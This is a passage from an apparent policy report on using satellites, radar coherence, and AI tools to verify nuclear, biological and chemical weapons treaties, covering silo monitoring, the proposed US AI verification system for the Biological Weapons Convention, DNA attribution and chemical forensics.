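The sharpest widely available commercial images have a resolution of about 30 centimetres, which is enough to tell one type of vehicle from another but may not be enough to see what is in a silo. One such image of a submarine with its hatches open shows five bumps in the tubes, which could be missile canisters or seals that keep out water. In 2019 President Trump posted a classified picture of a failed Iranian launch, from which outside analysts worked out that US spy satellites can resolve 10 centimetres or less. Morić and Korda think it is feasible to judge at that resolution, in good weather, whether a silo is loaded.

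A state could try to fool the satellite with an inflatable dummy missile, or with a cover that makes a full silo look empty. If both sides wanted the checks to work, they could paint the missile covers in distinctive colours, light the silos from inside and put radar reflectors in the empty ones. These measures make the images easier to interpret when a state is being honest, but they help less against a state that has decided to cheat, since it can paint a dummy in the same colours.

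Counting warheads requires a closer look, because one missile can carry several. Each sits in a re-entry vehicle, a cone that protects it on the way down through the atmosphere. New START inspectors chose a missile and counted the bumps under a cover that hid the re-entry vehicles' design. For a remote count, the crew would remove the missile's nose and leave the re-entry vehicles in the open while a satellite passed. Morić and Korda argue that the crew would not need covers, because a sensor hundreds of kilometres away could not reveal anything about the design.

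The satellite cannot distinguish a real warhead from a dummy, whereas New START's inspectors could use radiation detectors if the host declared that an object was not nuclear. But a state that wants to exceed its warhead limit gains nothing by displaying dummies, because every re-entry vehicle in view counts against it. The image therefore gives an upper limit on the number of warheads on that missile. The main risk is that the crew removes a re-entry vehicle before the satellite arrives.

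New START's inspectors kept the equipment in sight from start to finish so that the crew could not remove re-entry vehicles before the inspection. A satellite can observe the missile only for a moment. The inspecting party would therefore have to name the missile late enough that the crew could not remove any re-entry vehicles first, yet early enough that they could open it safely. Morić and Korda think the timing can work, but the two militaries would have to test it on real missiles because it depends on how quickly a trained crew can remove a re-entry vehicle.

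States might accept more remote checks than visits, since remote checks disturb a base less, and more checks would make cheating easier to catch. New START allowed ten visits a year to operating bases, with one missile opened for a warhead count each time. Suppose a state has 400 missiles and has put extra warheads on 40 of them. Ten random checks would have about a two in three chance of finding at least one of the 40, and forty checks about a 99% chance, provided every check shows the true load. But if the state has cheated on only 4 missiles, even forty checks would find one only about a third of the time.

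The two countries could also avoid looking inside missiles by adopting a counting rule, which assigns a fixed number of warheads to every missile of a type. New START did this for bombers, counting each as one warhead whatever it carried. With a rule for missiles, the countries would only need to count launchers, which satellites do well. However, the official total may be far from the real one. If the rule assigned each missile fewer warheads than it can hold, a state could fill each missile to capacity without breaking the agreement.

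### Watching storage sites for movement

Thousands of warheads are not on missiles, and New START did not limit them. They include shorter-range (non-strategic) weapons, of which Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 and the United States about 200. Morić and Korda propose that each state declare where it stores such warheads and announce before large vehicles enter or leave. Satellites would watch for traffic instead of trying to see the warheads.

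Satellites do not photograph these sites continuously, so a truck could come and go between passes. Radar may still show that it was there. Each radar echo has a strength and a phase, the point in its cycle at which the returning wave arrives. Analysts compare the echoes from the same patch of ground on two passes and compute their coherence:

coherence = |Σ a·b*| / √(Σ|a|² × Σ|b|²)

Here *a* and *b* are the echoes from the pixels in the patch on the first and second pass, and *b** is *b* with its phase reversed. If nothing has disturbed the ground, the echoes match and the coherence is close to 1. Tyres that crush gravel or press into soil rearrange the small surfaces that reflect the wave, and the coherence falls towards 0. A convoy's tracks can appear as dark lines on a coherence map even if they are invisible in an ordinary photograph. The satellite company ICEYE found military vehicle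 tracks this way near a base at Yelnya, in Russia, before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

If a solid object moves as a whole, its phase shifts instead. TerraSAR-X, the German satellite that imaged Dyagilevo, uses waves about 3 centimetres long. If an object moves 1 millimetre closer to the satellite, the round trip shortens by 2 millimetres, about a fifteenth of a wavelength. Analysts need a long series of images to measure such small shifts reliably. The IAEA already uses radar coherence to look for undisclosed activity at nuclear sites between observations.

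AI software would compare the radar data after each pass and alert inspectors to unusual disturbance. The inspected state could make movement easier to spot by covering access roads with compacted sand, which keeps its coherence well until something drives over it. It could also lay metal chains across the road, heavy enough that a truck would move them but wind would not. Concrete blocks in front of the bunker doors would force anyone removing a warhead to bring a crane, which would take longer and be easier to see.

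This alarm does not need to be trained on pictures of weapons. AlphaGalileo's *Using public satellite imagery* describes a similar method, which researchers at two Munich universities developed to find buildings destroyed in war. It tests statistically whether a building's coherence has dropped and requires no training data. The free satellite data it uses allow an assessment every 12 days, according to The Debrief. That is frequent enough for finding ruined buildings, but at a storage site, assessments 12 days apart would show that something heavy had used the road, not on which day or what it was carrying. Snow, rain and growing plants also reduce coherence, so at many Russian sites the method would work better in some months than in others.

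The air base at Lakenheath in England shows how much can remain unknown even at a well-photographed site. The Federation of American Scientists' *NATO Nuclear Posture Moving North* describes how researchers followed the construction of a security perimeter around aircraft shelters with underground vaults for US nuclear bombs, and matched their pictures to a blueprint in a local planning application. The fences and shelters are visible, but according to the federation's *A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age*, it is still unknown whether the bombs have arrived.

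For storage sites, Morić and Korda's plan still includes inspectors. Before satellite monitoring began, inspectors would visit places that a state had declared free of nuclear weapons and confirm that they were. Morić and Korda hope that states would accept these visits more readily, since the inspectors would not come near a weapon. Glaser and Niemeyer (2021) also treated satellites and other remote sensors as a complement to inspections that could make inspections less intrusive and perhaps cheaper.

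### Would a satellite see a missile being loaded?

A state could secretly put missiles into silos it has declared empty. A Sandia report from 2000, which Morić and Korda cite, estimated that loading a Russian SS-18, a very large missile, takes about 12 hours. The crew needs cranes, transport vehicles and guards. Many satellites can take images sharp enough to show the vehicles, which requires a resolution of only 2.5 to 4.5 metres, but it is difficult to have a satellite overhead at the right time.

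Imagine first that usable passes come at random, averaging three in 12 hours. The number of passes during the work then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for random events, and the chance that there are none is

P(no pass) = e^(−3) ≈ 5%

A satellite pass helps only if an analyst or software detects the crane in the picture. If software recognises a loading operation in 70% of the pictures that show one, the average number of effective passes drops from 3 to 2.1, and the chance of missing the operation rises to 12%.

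Cloud makes a bigger difference to optical satellites. If the sky were overcast half the time and the cloud changed at random from one pass to the next, the average would fall to 1.5 and the satellites would miss 22% of operations. But an overcast sky often stays overcast all day. If every 12-hour period were completely clear or overcast, the satellites would miss every operation in the overcast periods and 5% in the clear ones, or 52% in all. The crew can also check the forecast and start when cloud is on the way. Radar satellites largely remove this problem, which is one reason Morić and Korda rely on them.

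Radar does not help with the other problem, that anyone can calculate when a satellite will pass. Three passes in 12 hours means six a day. If they came every four hours, no 12-hour operation could escape them. But if all six came between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m., the silo would be unwatched for the next 20 hours. A crew that started just after the last pass would finish around 2 a.m., and the satellites would miss it every time, even though they still passed six times a day. Optical satellites tend to bunch this way because operators choose orbits that cross each place at about the same hour of daylight.

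The longest gap between satellite passes matters more than the average number of passes. Morić and Korda acknowledge that a state could time its work to the gaps, and they say both countries would need images at intervals shorter than the time it takes to load a silo. They cite Morić's simulations as evidence that commercial satellites alone can provide images that often. An inspecting party should ask how long the longest gap over each silo is, in winter as well as summer, and could shorten it by buying images from several companies whose satellites have different orbits.

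A state that cheats repeatedly is also more likely to be caught, unless satellite coverage has a reliable gap. Even if satellites missed 52% of operations, the chance that ten separate operations would all go undetected would be about 1 in 600. But if the crew can always work in the same gap, work on the tenth missile is no more likely to be detected than work on the first. The state might also pass the work off as maintenance, which looks much the same from above. Morić and Korda reply that too much maintenance over several months would look suspicious.

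The 12 hours apply to a whole missile. Adding warheads to a missile already in its silo may take less time, and it is the fastest way for both countries to expand their arsenals. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, estimates that they could field hundreds of additional weapons within weeks. Crews would have to work on many silos to do this, so the satellites would have dozens of chances to detect it. But the satellites would probably miss a few missiles altered during genuine maintenance.

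### What remote monitoring has managed so far

The best evidence that satellites can suffice comes from January 2025, when the United States judged, without recent inspections, that Russia had not gone far above New START's limits. Morić and Korda conclude that remote monitoring could detect significant violations for at least two years after the last inspection, even without Russia's cooperation.

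This is encouraging but limited evidence. As far as anyone knows, there was no large violation in those years, so the US judgement shows that analysts were confident, but not that they would have caught one. They also had intercepted signals, which national technical means include along with satellite images. And they could compare what they saw with about twelve years of Russian declarations, some of which inspectors had checked on site. That information becomes outdated as Russia replaces its missiles and moves its units. The slight excess of warheads that US officials suspected in 2024 is also the kind of violation that satellites are worst at finding.

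People probably did most of this analysis. Intelligence agencies have tried to automate the reading of overhead images since the Cold War, according to *Sensing the Threat* (2026), a report by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank that wants the government to adopt AI faster. The think tank considers automated change detection mature but says that US agencies underuse it, partly because of their habits and purchasing rules. It recommends that machines look at images first and that people make the final judgement. Morić and Korda's plan would need something similar as the number of images grows. Photographing forty bases six times a day would produce 240 images daily, which a team of analysts could just about manage, but they could not also compare radar images of every road around every storage site.

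### Too few pictures to learn from

An algorithm that counts bombers or spots mobile launchers has to learn from examples, and few exist. Armies keep launchers under cover, and a country may own only a few dozen of a given type. Developers can make artificial images instead, but researchers have already found a weakness in this approach when applying it to nuclear power plants.

In *Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery*, Hoster, Al-Sayed, Biessmann and colleagues (2024) produced artificial pictures of nuclear plants for a verification exercise. They gave an image generator a text description and a picture of a real plant to imitate. The generator had learned what a nuclear plant looks like from what was probably a small number of real images, so its output tended to resemble existing plants. A detector trained on pictures like these might do well on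 familiar designs but miss an unusual one. Artificial pictures of missile launchers would probably have the same bias, and a state trying to hide a launcher would have good reason to make it look unusual.

The available images also cover some countries much better than others. *SATIN* (2023), which presents a large collection of satellite image sets for testing AI models, reports that most of the older and best-known sets were limited to particular places, typically North America, Europe and China. These sets show general scenes of land and buildings, but weapons images are likely to be at least as uneven, because the United States publishes far more about its forces than Russia or China does. The model that scored best on the collection had received extra training on only a small amount of satellite imagery, so a modest number of the right images may help a lot.

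Uneven training could unintentionally make an agreement unfair. Suppose two countries each have 60 bombers in the open, and the software finds 95% of one country's aircraft and 80% of the other's. It would report 57 and 48. The second country could then add bombers with less risk of discovery, and the first would have good reason to distrust the count. Sara Al-Sayed, an engineer who worked on the artificial power plants, now studies how bias in training data might affect the interpretation of images of strategic weapons, according to a profile by the Union of Concerned Scientists, the US advocacy group where she is a fellow. In 2026 she published a journal article on using AI and satellite images for trustworthy verification.

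Each state could help ease the shortage by supplying labelled pictures of its own bombers and launchers. The other side would want to test the trained software on pictures it had chosen itself. The United States and Russia already hold much of the data for such a test. For about twelve years under New START they exchanged figures for each base, and satellites photographed many of those bases over the same period. Engineers could run the software on the old pictures and compare its counts with the declared figures, separately for each country. The counts would not match exactly, since a bomber assigned to a base may have been flying that day, but a large difference between the two countries' error rates should still show up.

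## Could AI verify the ban on biological weapons?

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead other countries in enforcing the BWC with the help of "an AI verification system that everyone can trust." By early December 2026 no description of the system or budget for it had appeared. Some of the tools it might contain exist, and researchers have tested a few of them fairly well. But those tests do not measure whether a tool can identify the purpose of a laboratory's work, and that purpose usually determines whether a state has broken the treaty.

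### From a speech to a side event

The announcement surprised diplomats because the United States had rejected the 2001 protocol and mostly avoided the subject of verification since. It took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, according to *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on the disarmament blog The Trench. Trump tied the idea to "reckless experiments overseas", which he blamed for the COVID-19 pandemic, and hoped that the UN would play a constructive role. Neither the White House nor the State Department released a plan.

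Some early reactions were warm. Russia called the proposal "brilliant", although it had spent years spreading disinformation about US-backed laboratories in Ukraine (Fluegel, 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*). NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, called the use of advanced technology to strengthen the treaty "a promising step".

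The 8–12 December 2025 session of the member states' working group on strengthening the BWC was the first good occasion to supply details. The United States submitted no working paper. Instead, at a lunchtime side event on 15 December, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help states fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, watch supply chains, detect and trace attacks, and screen DNA orders. Most of this would help governments apply the treaty at home. DiNanno said that AI might "possibly support eventual verification measures", but he did not describe any. When an NGO representative asked how anyone would show that such a system worked, the officials sidestepped the question.

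The working group met again in February and August 2026. The daily reports in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) cover the August negotiations on verification in detail and mention no US AI system. The members were still negotiating a much earlier step, a new group that would work out possible verification measures. The United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding", and India wanted any arrangement to treat all members equally. By the end of the week the members had provisionally agreed on almost all the sub-paragraphs about what the new group could discuss.

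That agreement lapses unless the members adopt the whole report by consensus. Iran and Russia both raised objections in recent sessions, and Russia blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting in December 2025, less than three months after praising Trump's idea. The working group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group in a video message that the treaty still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

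### Why biology is the hard case

New START limited the number of launchers, which inspectors could count, and exceeding the limit was a violation whatever the state intended. The BWC sets no numerical limit. Its first article bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, such as preventing disease. The Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* explains that this wording, known as the general purpose criterion, also covers technologies that did not exist when diplomats drafted it. But it also makes legality depend on purpose, so the same anthrax culture can be lawful in a vaccine project and unlawful in a weapons project.

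A biological programme can also fit into far less space than a uranium enrichment plant, and nearly all its equipment is dual use, meaning that it has both peaceful and weapons uses. Fluegel points out that a state can make a medicine and a weapon with the same machines and processes. Staff can clean a laboratory quickly if they expect visitors, adds Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*

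UN inspectors in Iraq needed years to prove a violation, even with far more access than any outside AI would have. After the 1991 Gulf War they visited Al Hakam, a remote plant that had produced anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin but that Iraq said made animal feed. Iraq admitted producing them only in 1995, after the inspectors had learned, among other things, that it had imported much more growth medium than its hospitals could use.

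Experts have also wrongly identified equipment as part of a weapons programme. In May 2003 the CIA described two trailers captured in Iraq as mobile plants for making biological agents. The following year, the US-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that the trailers had almost certainly produced hydrogen, which Iraq used in weather balloons. The CIA's analysts could study the trailers directly, whereas an AI verifier would often have only a photograph or a purchase order.

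Sometimes the facts are clear and only the purpose is in dispute. In 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the Pentagon had built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial parts, to learn whether someone else could do so without attracting notice. The staff made only harmless bacteria, and US officials considered the project defensive, but a foreign analyst who had discovered the building might reasonably have disagreed. In 2019, according to Portside's *Sunday Science*, US defence officials confronted their Chinese counterparts over experiments with marine neurotoxins in Chinese military laboratories. Many of these toxins have no antidote, which gives military doctors a good reason to study them but also makes the research worrying.

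Bayes' rule, which the test-ban network's software uses to weigh possible explosions, helps to show which evidence is worth collecting:

odds of a weapons programme after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | weapons) / P(evidence | peaceful)

Suppose 90% of weapons programmes have a high-containment laboratory, and so do 75% of comparable defensive ones. Finding such a laboratory multiplies the odds that a programme is for weapons by only 1.2. Now suppose 40% of weapons programmes and 4% of peaceful ones have fermenters far too large for the vaccine they are said to produce. Finding such fermenters multiplies the odds by ten. An AI system should therefore look for contradictions between a site's stated purpose and its activities, since dangerous work alone is weak evidence of a weapons programme.

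However, combining clues can mislead when they are related. If military ownership, a guarded perimeter and a short publication list each tripled the odds of a weapons programme, and the three clues were independent, together they would multiply the odds by 27. But military laboratories usually have guards and often restrict publication, so the second and third clues may add almost nothing to the first. Software that treated them as independent would rate most of the world's military medical institutes as highly suspicious.

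Nobody knows the real percentages, because so few weapons programmes have come to light. Possible programmes also vary widely. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that measures under the treaty must also address threats to agriculture and materiel, so software that looked only for human diseases would miss part of the problem. The International Science Council (2025) likewise considers lists of dangerous pathogens increasingly inadequate as a basis for verification.

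### National declarations

BWC members have agreed to exchange annual reports called confidence-building measures. The forms cover high-containment laboratories, vaccine plants, unusual outbreaks and past weapons programmes. For biodefence sites, they also include the floor area of the laboratories, the number and type of staff, and a list of publications. Software could compare these details with other sources or with the same state's report from the year before.

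Language models can translate the forms, put them into a common format and point out gaps. If a site reports that its laboratory space has doubled but its staff and budget have not changed, an analyst could ask why. The explanation may be harmless, such as a new building that has not opened yet. The main benefit would be making the reports easier to compile and compare, since governments often submit them late or incomplete.

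In 2025, only 113 of the treaty's nearly 190 members submitted a report, and 74 of these restricted access to theirs, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review. A system limited to public reports would therefore have 39, about a fifth of the membership, and would scrutinise the most open states hardest. Restricted reports are normally available to other members, so a system run by the treaty's support unit could have all 113, but it would still have no reports from the remaining 40% of members.

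A consistent report could still be false. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug maker. It left the programme out of its reports. Russia acknowledged the programme on one of the forms in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

*Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, says that neither BWC reporting nor the related reports to the UN Security Council had used AI by March 2026. It describes the broader ideas for detecting weapons programmes with AI as "largely untested".

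Laboratories hold more detailed records, such as stock lists, door logs and equipment data. These are increasingly digital, but national regulators still compare many of them by hand. Smith and colleagues report that drug manufacturers and other closely regulated industries already use AI to detect anomalies in comparable data. A regulator could use the same methods to notice that a freezer's contents do not match the inventory. This could catch a careless or criminal employee, but not a state weapons programme, because the regulator and the laboratory would answer to the same government.

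### Publications and staff

Scientists reveal a good deal about their institutes by publishing. An AI system could read papers, patents, job advertisements and conference programmes in many languages and map who works where and on what. It could find, for instance, that a declared vaccine institute had hired mostly specialists in a field that vaccine work does not require. It could also compare the number of staff a site declares with the number of people who name it as their employer in papers.

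A sudden drop in publications may also be informative, and Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests flagging laboratories where this happens. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the Allies were probably building a bomb. Flerov was right, but he knew the field and who should have been publishing in it. Laboratories also publish less when a grant ends, a leading scientist retires or a company wants to protect a product.

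Developers could test such a system by giving it the scientific literature of the 1980s and checking whether it singled out the Soviet institutes. However, only a few programmes from the treaty's lifetime are well documented, chiefly those of the Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa. Even if a tool flagged all three countries, its true miss rate could be as high as 63%, by the same arithmetic that applied to Euratom's 11 camera events. A general model has also been trained on books about Biopreparat, so it might recognise the institutes' names instead of using evidence from their papers. The testers would have to disguise the names, places and dates, and mix in peaceful institutes that look similar.

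Publications also leave out much of the knowledge a weapons programme needs. Kathleen Vogel, who studies how analysts assess biological threats, argues that AI works from codified data and misses tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn by practice and rarely write down. An institute's papers may show that its staff understand a pathogen, but not whether they could turn it into a weapon.

### Satellite images of known laboratories

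Satellite images can show construction, fences, traffic and some rooftop equipment, which are useful signs at a site that analysts already suspect. In 2024 *The Washington Post* published images of Sergiev Posad-6, a Russian military complex where Soviet scientists once worked on biological weapons. The images showed about ten new buildings, and outside experts thought that some had the ventilation and security typical of high-containment laboratories. Russia presented the work there as defensive, and the images could not show whether it was, because a defensive laboratory needs the same ventilation.

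The Cold War record supports the same conclusion. US satellites photographed Soviet biological sites for years, but Western governments understood the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and could tell them what the buildings were for.

Change detection could still save analysts time by alerting them when a known site expands. Declared floor areas would make the alerts more useful, since a large new wing should appear in the next annual report. To find undeclared laboratories, software would have to learn what distinguishes them from ordinary hospitals, universities and drug factories, and it would have few examples to learn from. The Global BioLabs project counted about 70 laboratories of the highest containment level worldwide in 2023, including planned ones, and a weapons laboratory might not look like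 any of them.

### Signs of engineering in DNA

Investigators who have a sample of a suspicious microbe can sequence its DNA and look for signs of genetic engineering. Genetic engineers often insert genes from another species, together with standard sequences that help them control or select the modified cells. Software can compare the sample's DNA with the genomes of natural relatives and with libraries of sequences commonly used in laboratories.

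Tools for finding engineered DNA have been tested blind. Several teams built them under FELIX, a US intelligence research programme. One tool, GUARDIAN, combines several detection methods because no single method catches everything. *Ensemble Detection of DNA Engineering Signatures* (Adler et al., 2024) reports that GUARDIAN detected inserted sequences in 13 target organisms, with so few false alarms that experts did not have to review the results. Small changes to an organism's own genes are harder to recognise because natural mutation produces them too, so a negative result does not show that a microbe is natural.

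Even a perfect detector of genetic engineering would not identify violations. Drug companies engineer bacteria to make insulin, and many modern vaccines contain engineered viruses. A state can also break the treaty with a natural pathogen, such as the anthrax that escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed tainted meat. Matthew Meselson and colleagues settled the question in *Science* in 1994, using interviews, gravestones and weather records to show that the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the plant.

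The origin of COVID-19, to which Trump alluded in the speech, is another reason for caution. Scientists had the virus's genome within weeks, and in 2021 most US intelligence agencies judged, with low confidence, that the virus was probably not engineered. But the sequence data did not settle whether the outbreak had started in a laboratory, which governments were arguing about and the agencies still disagreed on.

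### Tracing a sequence to a laboratory

Attribution tries to identify who designed an engineered sequence. Laboratories reuse favourite parts, join them in familiar ways and pass these habits on to their students, so a design may contain clues to its origin. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats attribution as a form of deterrence, because a state may hold back from an attack that it expects others to trace.

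Nielsen and Voigt ran the first large test of AI for this purpose in 2018. They used plasmids, small rings of DNA that researchers share through a repository called Addgene. Their neural network identified the right laboratory 48% of the time. In 2020 Alley and colleagues reached 70% accuracy among more than 1,300 laboratories, where a random guess would be right less than 0.1% of the time. Their network learned recurring DNA motifs and used basic facts about each plasmid, such as which antibiotic resistance it confers.

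Alley and colleagues also worked on calibration. A well-calibrated model is right in about 80% of the cases to which it assigns 80% confidence, and theirs came within 1.6% of perfect calibration. An investigator can combine a calibrated probability with other evidence, but would not know how far to trust a name alone.

Results then improved quickly. In 2021 Wang and colleagues reached 76% with PlasmidHawk, which compares sequences directly and uses no neural network. In a public competition whose results Crook and colleagues published in 2022, the best teams beat earlier models by about 10 percentage points.

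These scores come from tests that were easier than a real investigation. Every plasmid came from a laboratory that had openly deposited others, so the correct laboratory was always on the list of possible answers. A secret weapons laboratory would not be on the list, and a model that had to choose from it would name an innocent one. A state might also copy another laboratory's style to frame it. The results may not carry over to a whole bacterium or virus with a few genetic changes, because a plasmid is a small, heavily designed piece of DNA.

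The investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States shows what attribution can contribute under better conditions. The FBI found four distinctive mutations in the letters' anthrax and looked for them in about a thousand samples from laboratories that held the same strain. Eight samples had all four, which led investigators to one flask at a US Army institute. But the National Academies concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The FBI could demand samples from American laboratories, whereas an international investigator would need foreign governments, including the one under suspicion, to hand theirs over.

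### Screening DNA orders

Many biologists order custom DNA from specialist companies. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, voluntarily check the customer and the sequence before filling an order. Traditional screening compares orders with lists of regulated pathogens and toxins, so a new sequence that doesn't resemble anything on those lists may pass.

AI makes this gap more pressing because it can redesign proteins. Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that one screening tool caught only about 23% of AI-redesigned sequences before a software update. After the update, the tools caught an average of 72% of them and 97% of those judged most likely to work. The first figure is for a single weak tool and the later ones are averages, so comparing them overstates the typical improvement.

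DNA order screening has better test results than most of the other proposals, but it mainly prevents misuse by private customers. A government can make its own DNA or order a domestic company to fill a request without screening it. Screening records might occasionally show that a foreign institute had ordered unusual DNA. But before the records could be used for verification, companies in many countries would have to share confidential orders with an international body, which current voluntary screening does not require.

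### What a usable system would need

In *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, Annett, Giordano and Melley (2026) assess the use of AI to monitor dual-use research, procurement networks, satellite images and open sources, and outline six core competencies that verification with AI would require. They argue for purpose-built systems, transparency, auditability and sustained human oversight, and think legitimacy depends on multilateral cooperation and international standards. In their view, AI cannot replace human judgment where a finding of non-compliance would have grave consequences.

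In biology, a purpose-built system would need examples of ordinary defensive research, so that it did not flag every laboratory that studies anthrax. To audit a warning, an analyst would need to see the papers, images and purchase records behind it, and to check whether three apparently separate clues came from the same newspaper story. Human oversight would require biologists who know why a laboratory might buy a particular machine, and few foreign ministries employ many of them.

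Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes a procedure for handling the warnings. The suspected state would receive a notice with explicit reasons and a deadline for a written reply. If doubts remained, members could turn to the consultations that Article V of the treaty already provides for. This procedure suits the evidence well because most of the clues described above are strong enough to justify questioning a state, but very few are strong enough to justify accusing it.

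The same article suggests a one-year voluntary trial that would use only annual reports and public data. The organisers would measure whether reports became more complete, how many clarifying exchanges followed and whether members found the process fair. These measures are sensible for judging the reporting process, but the trial could succeed on all of them without showing that the system can detect a weapons programme. With little extra effort, the organisers could add a harder test by including invented countries, some with a hidden weapons programme and others with only a secretive defensive one, and counting how often the system told them apart.

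### The sceptics and the political opening

The Trench objects partly that there is nothing to evaluate. Its author, who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, had expected a concept note or working paper if the US initiative were real. Instead, the side event offered introductory talks on AI and listed applications in medicine and preparedness that were only weakly related to verification. The post also notes that Trump improvised about nuclear weapons and AI during the speech but never about the treaty, which may mean he had given it little thought. That inference is speculative. The lack of documents is better evidence, and none had appeared by the time the working group met in August 2026.

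Even a well-designed proposal would face a deeper objection. Fluegel reports that some experts increasingly believe true verification of the BWC may be impossible, because an observer cannot readily distinguish legitimate research from a covert weapons programme. More computing power does not help if the two leave the same traces, though it does when public information contains a relevant contradiction that nobody has had time to find. Nobody knows how often that happens, and both enthusiasts and sceptics are largely guessing.

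In *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, Revill (2024), who works at UNIDIR, gives the enthusiasts some support, since open-source research and microbial forensics (the study of microbes as evidence) now offer verification options that negotiators lacked around 2000. But he also sees a gap between what is technically possible and what the treaty's members consider acceptable. Their objections to letting outsiders into laboratories are one reason for the interest in AI, which could work remotely.

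Fluegel accepts the technical doubts but thinks it matters more that a US president publicly asked for verification, after decades in which US officials had responded to such calls with tepid and ambiguous statements. Fluegel advises the other members to use this opening to strengthen the treaty however they can, even in ways that have little to do with verification. They could, for example, invite the United States to supply AI tools that help poorer countries with biomedical research and annual reports. That might appeal to an administration that wants to export American AI, and would also meet a long-standing demand for technical cooperation.

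This is a reasonable political strategy, and it does not require AI to infer a laboratory's purpose. Its weakness is that it needs sustained American interest. Fluegel warned in December 2025 that Washington might abandon the commitment if nobody acted on it soon. Eight months later in Geneva, the US delegation questioned whether verification arrangements should be legally binding. It also objected to letting donors other than member states contribute to the treaty's cooperation fund, a proposal that every other delegation that spoke supported.

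## Could AI find hidden chemical weapons work and illicit trade?

The Chemical Weapons Convention has an inspectorate and compulsory declarations, which the BWC lacks. But many of the chemicals and machines that a weapons programme needs also have ordinary industrial uses, and a secret plant may look like any other chemical plant from above. Investigators therefore rely heavily on records and residues. AI can help them compare states' declarations, work out which production method a chemical sample came from, and identify companies whose purchases resemble earlier weapons procurement. Some of these tools do well on cases similar to their training data, but there is much less evidence that they would find a programme that works in a new way.

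### Declarations that do not match

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the chemicals of most concern in three schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. Members declare the plants that make or use these chemicals above set quantities, as well as imports and exports of the chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit declared plants to check that the equipment and records fit the declared purpose, and they can take samples. Members can also request challenge inspections, but none did so in the treaty's first 28 years.

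The declarations are hard to analyse. About 90 states submit them, and nearly a third send printed pages, handwriting or non-standard electronic files, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the OPCW's scientific advisers. Declarations range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages and may be in any of six languages. Staff have to enter much of the information by hand.

The advisers make 16 recommendations, including AI for training inspectors and a secure chatbot for staff. For verification, their most concrete proposal is software that would read and translate the declarations, extract the figures and store them in a searchable database. It would preserve each state's exact wording, including obvious mistakes, because a mistake may be a discrepancy that an analyst needs to see. Experts would check every record, and the OPCW would start with a small pilot. The IAEA is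 already developing similar tools with language models, on computers not connected to outside networks.

AI could make it easier for analysts to compare trading partners' declarations. Suppose one state declares that it exported 40 tonnes of a listed chemical to a neighbour, and the neighbour declares imports of 25 tonnes. The other 15 tonnes may have left in December and arrived in January, or someone may have diverted them. Finding the gap takes only subtraction, so AI would mainly help by reading the documents. The comparison needs at least one honest partner, and it can't detect a chemical that a state makes secretly at home.

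### Comparing impurities

When a sample leaves the site, two laboratories analyse it and compare the results with a pure standard or the OPCW's database. This identifies the chemical but not its origin. To investigate the origin, chemists use chemical forensics. Every batch contains small amounts of impurities, including leftover ingredients, by-products and sometimes traces of its container. Chemists compare these impurities with those in reference samples to judge whether two samples share a source or how a sample was made.

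OPCW's *Chemical Forensics* (2026) describes how investigators have already made such comparisons in Syria. They matched the sarin from two attacks on Ltamenah in March 2017 to sarin from the government's weapons programme. But the impurities in mustard gas from a 2015 attack on Marea pointed to an improvised production method and did not fit the government's stockpile, so the investigators considered it extremely unlikely that the gas had come from that stockpile.

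Both findings depended on knowing the composition of the government's own chemicals. An international mission had collected some samples in 2014 while removing Syria's declared stockpile. The OPCW's advisers say that no known method can trace an agent to a particular factory without specific reference samples. Chemical forensics can therefore help explain an attack, but it cannot locate a secret factory whose products nobody has sampled. Investigators can also read too much into a single result, as in the dispute over a soil sample from Sudan's Al-Shifa factory, which the United States bombed in 1998.

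Machine learning helps when a profile contains too many compounds for a chemist to compare by eye. In *Route Determination of Sulfur Mustard Using Nontargeted Chemical Attribution Signature Screening*, Höjer Holmgren, Mörén and colleagues (2021) trained models on mustard gas from 11 production methods, with four batches of each, using 714 compounds that might distinguish the methods. One model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a random part of the data. It identified the right method for 10 of 11 test samples. Nine of the samples came from new batches that the chemists made about two years later. The other two were mixtures of the training batches, which presumably made them easier to identify.

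The test had only eleven samples, so a model that was right 64% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting at least ten right. The models also did worse on more realistic samples. The chemists added a little mustard gas to soil and cloth, then asked only which of three methods the makers had used for the final production step. The models got 12 of 18 soil samples and 11 of 15 cloth samples right, where guessing would get about a third. These samples had been stored overnight, whereas samples from a real attack may have spent weeks in the sun and rain.

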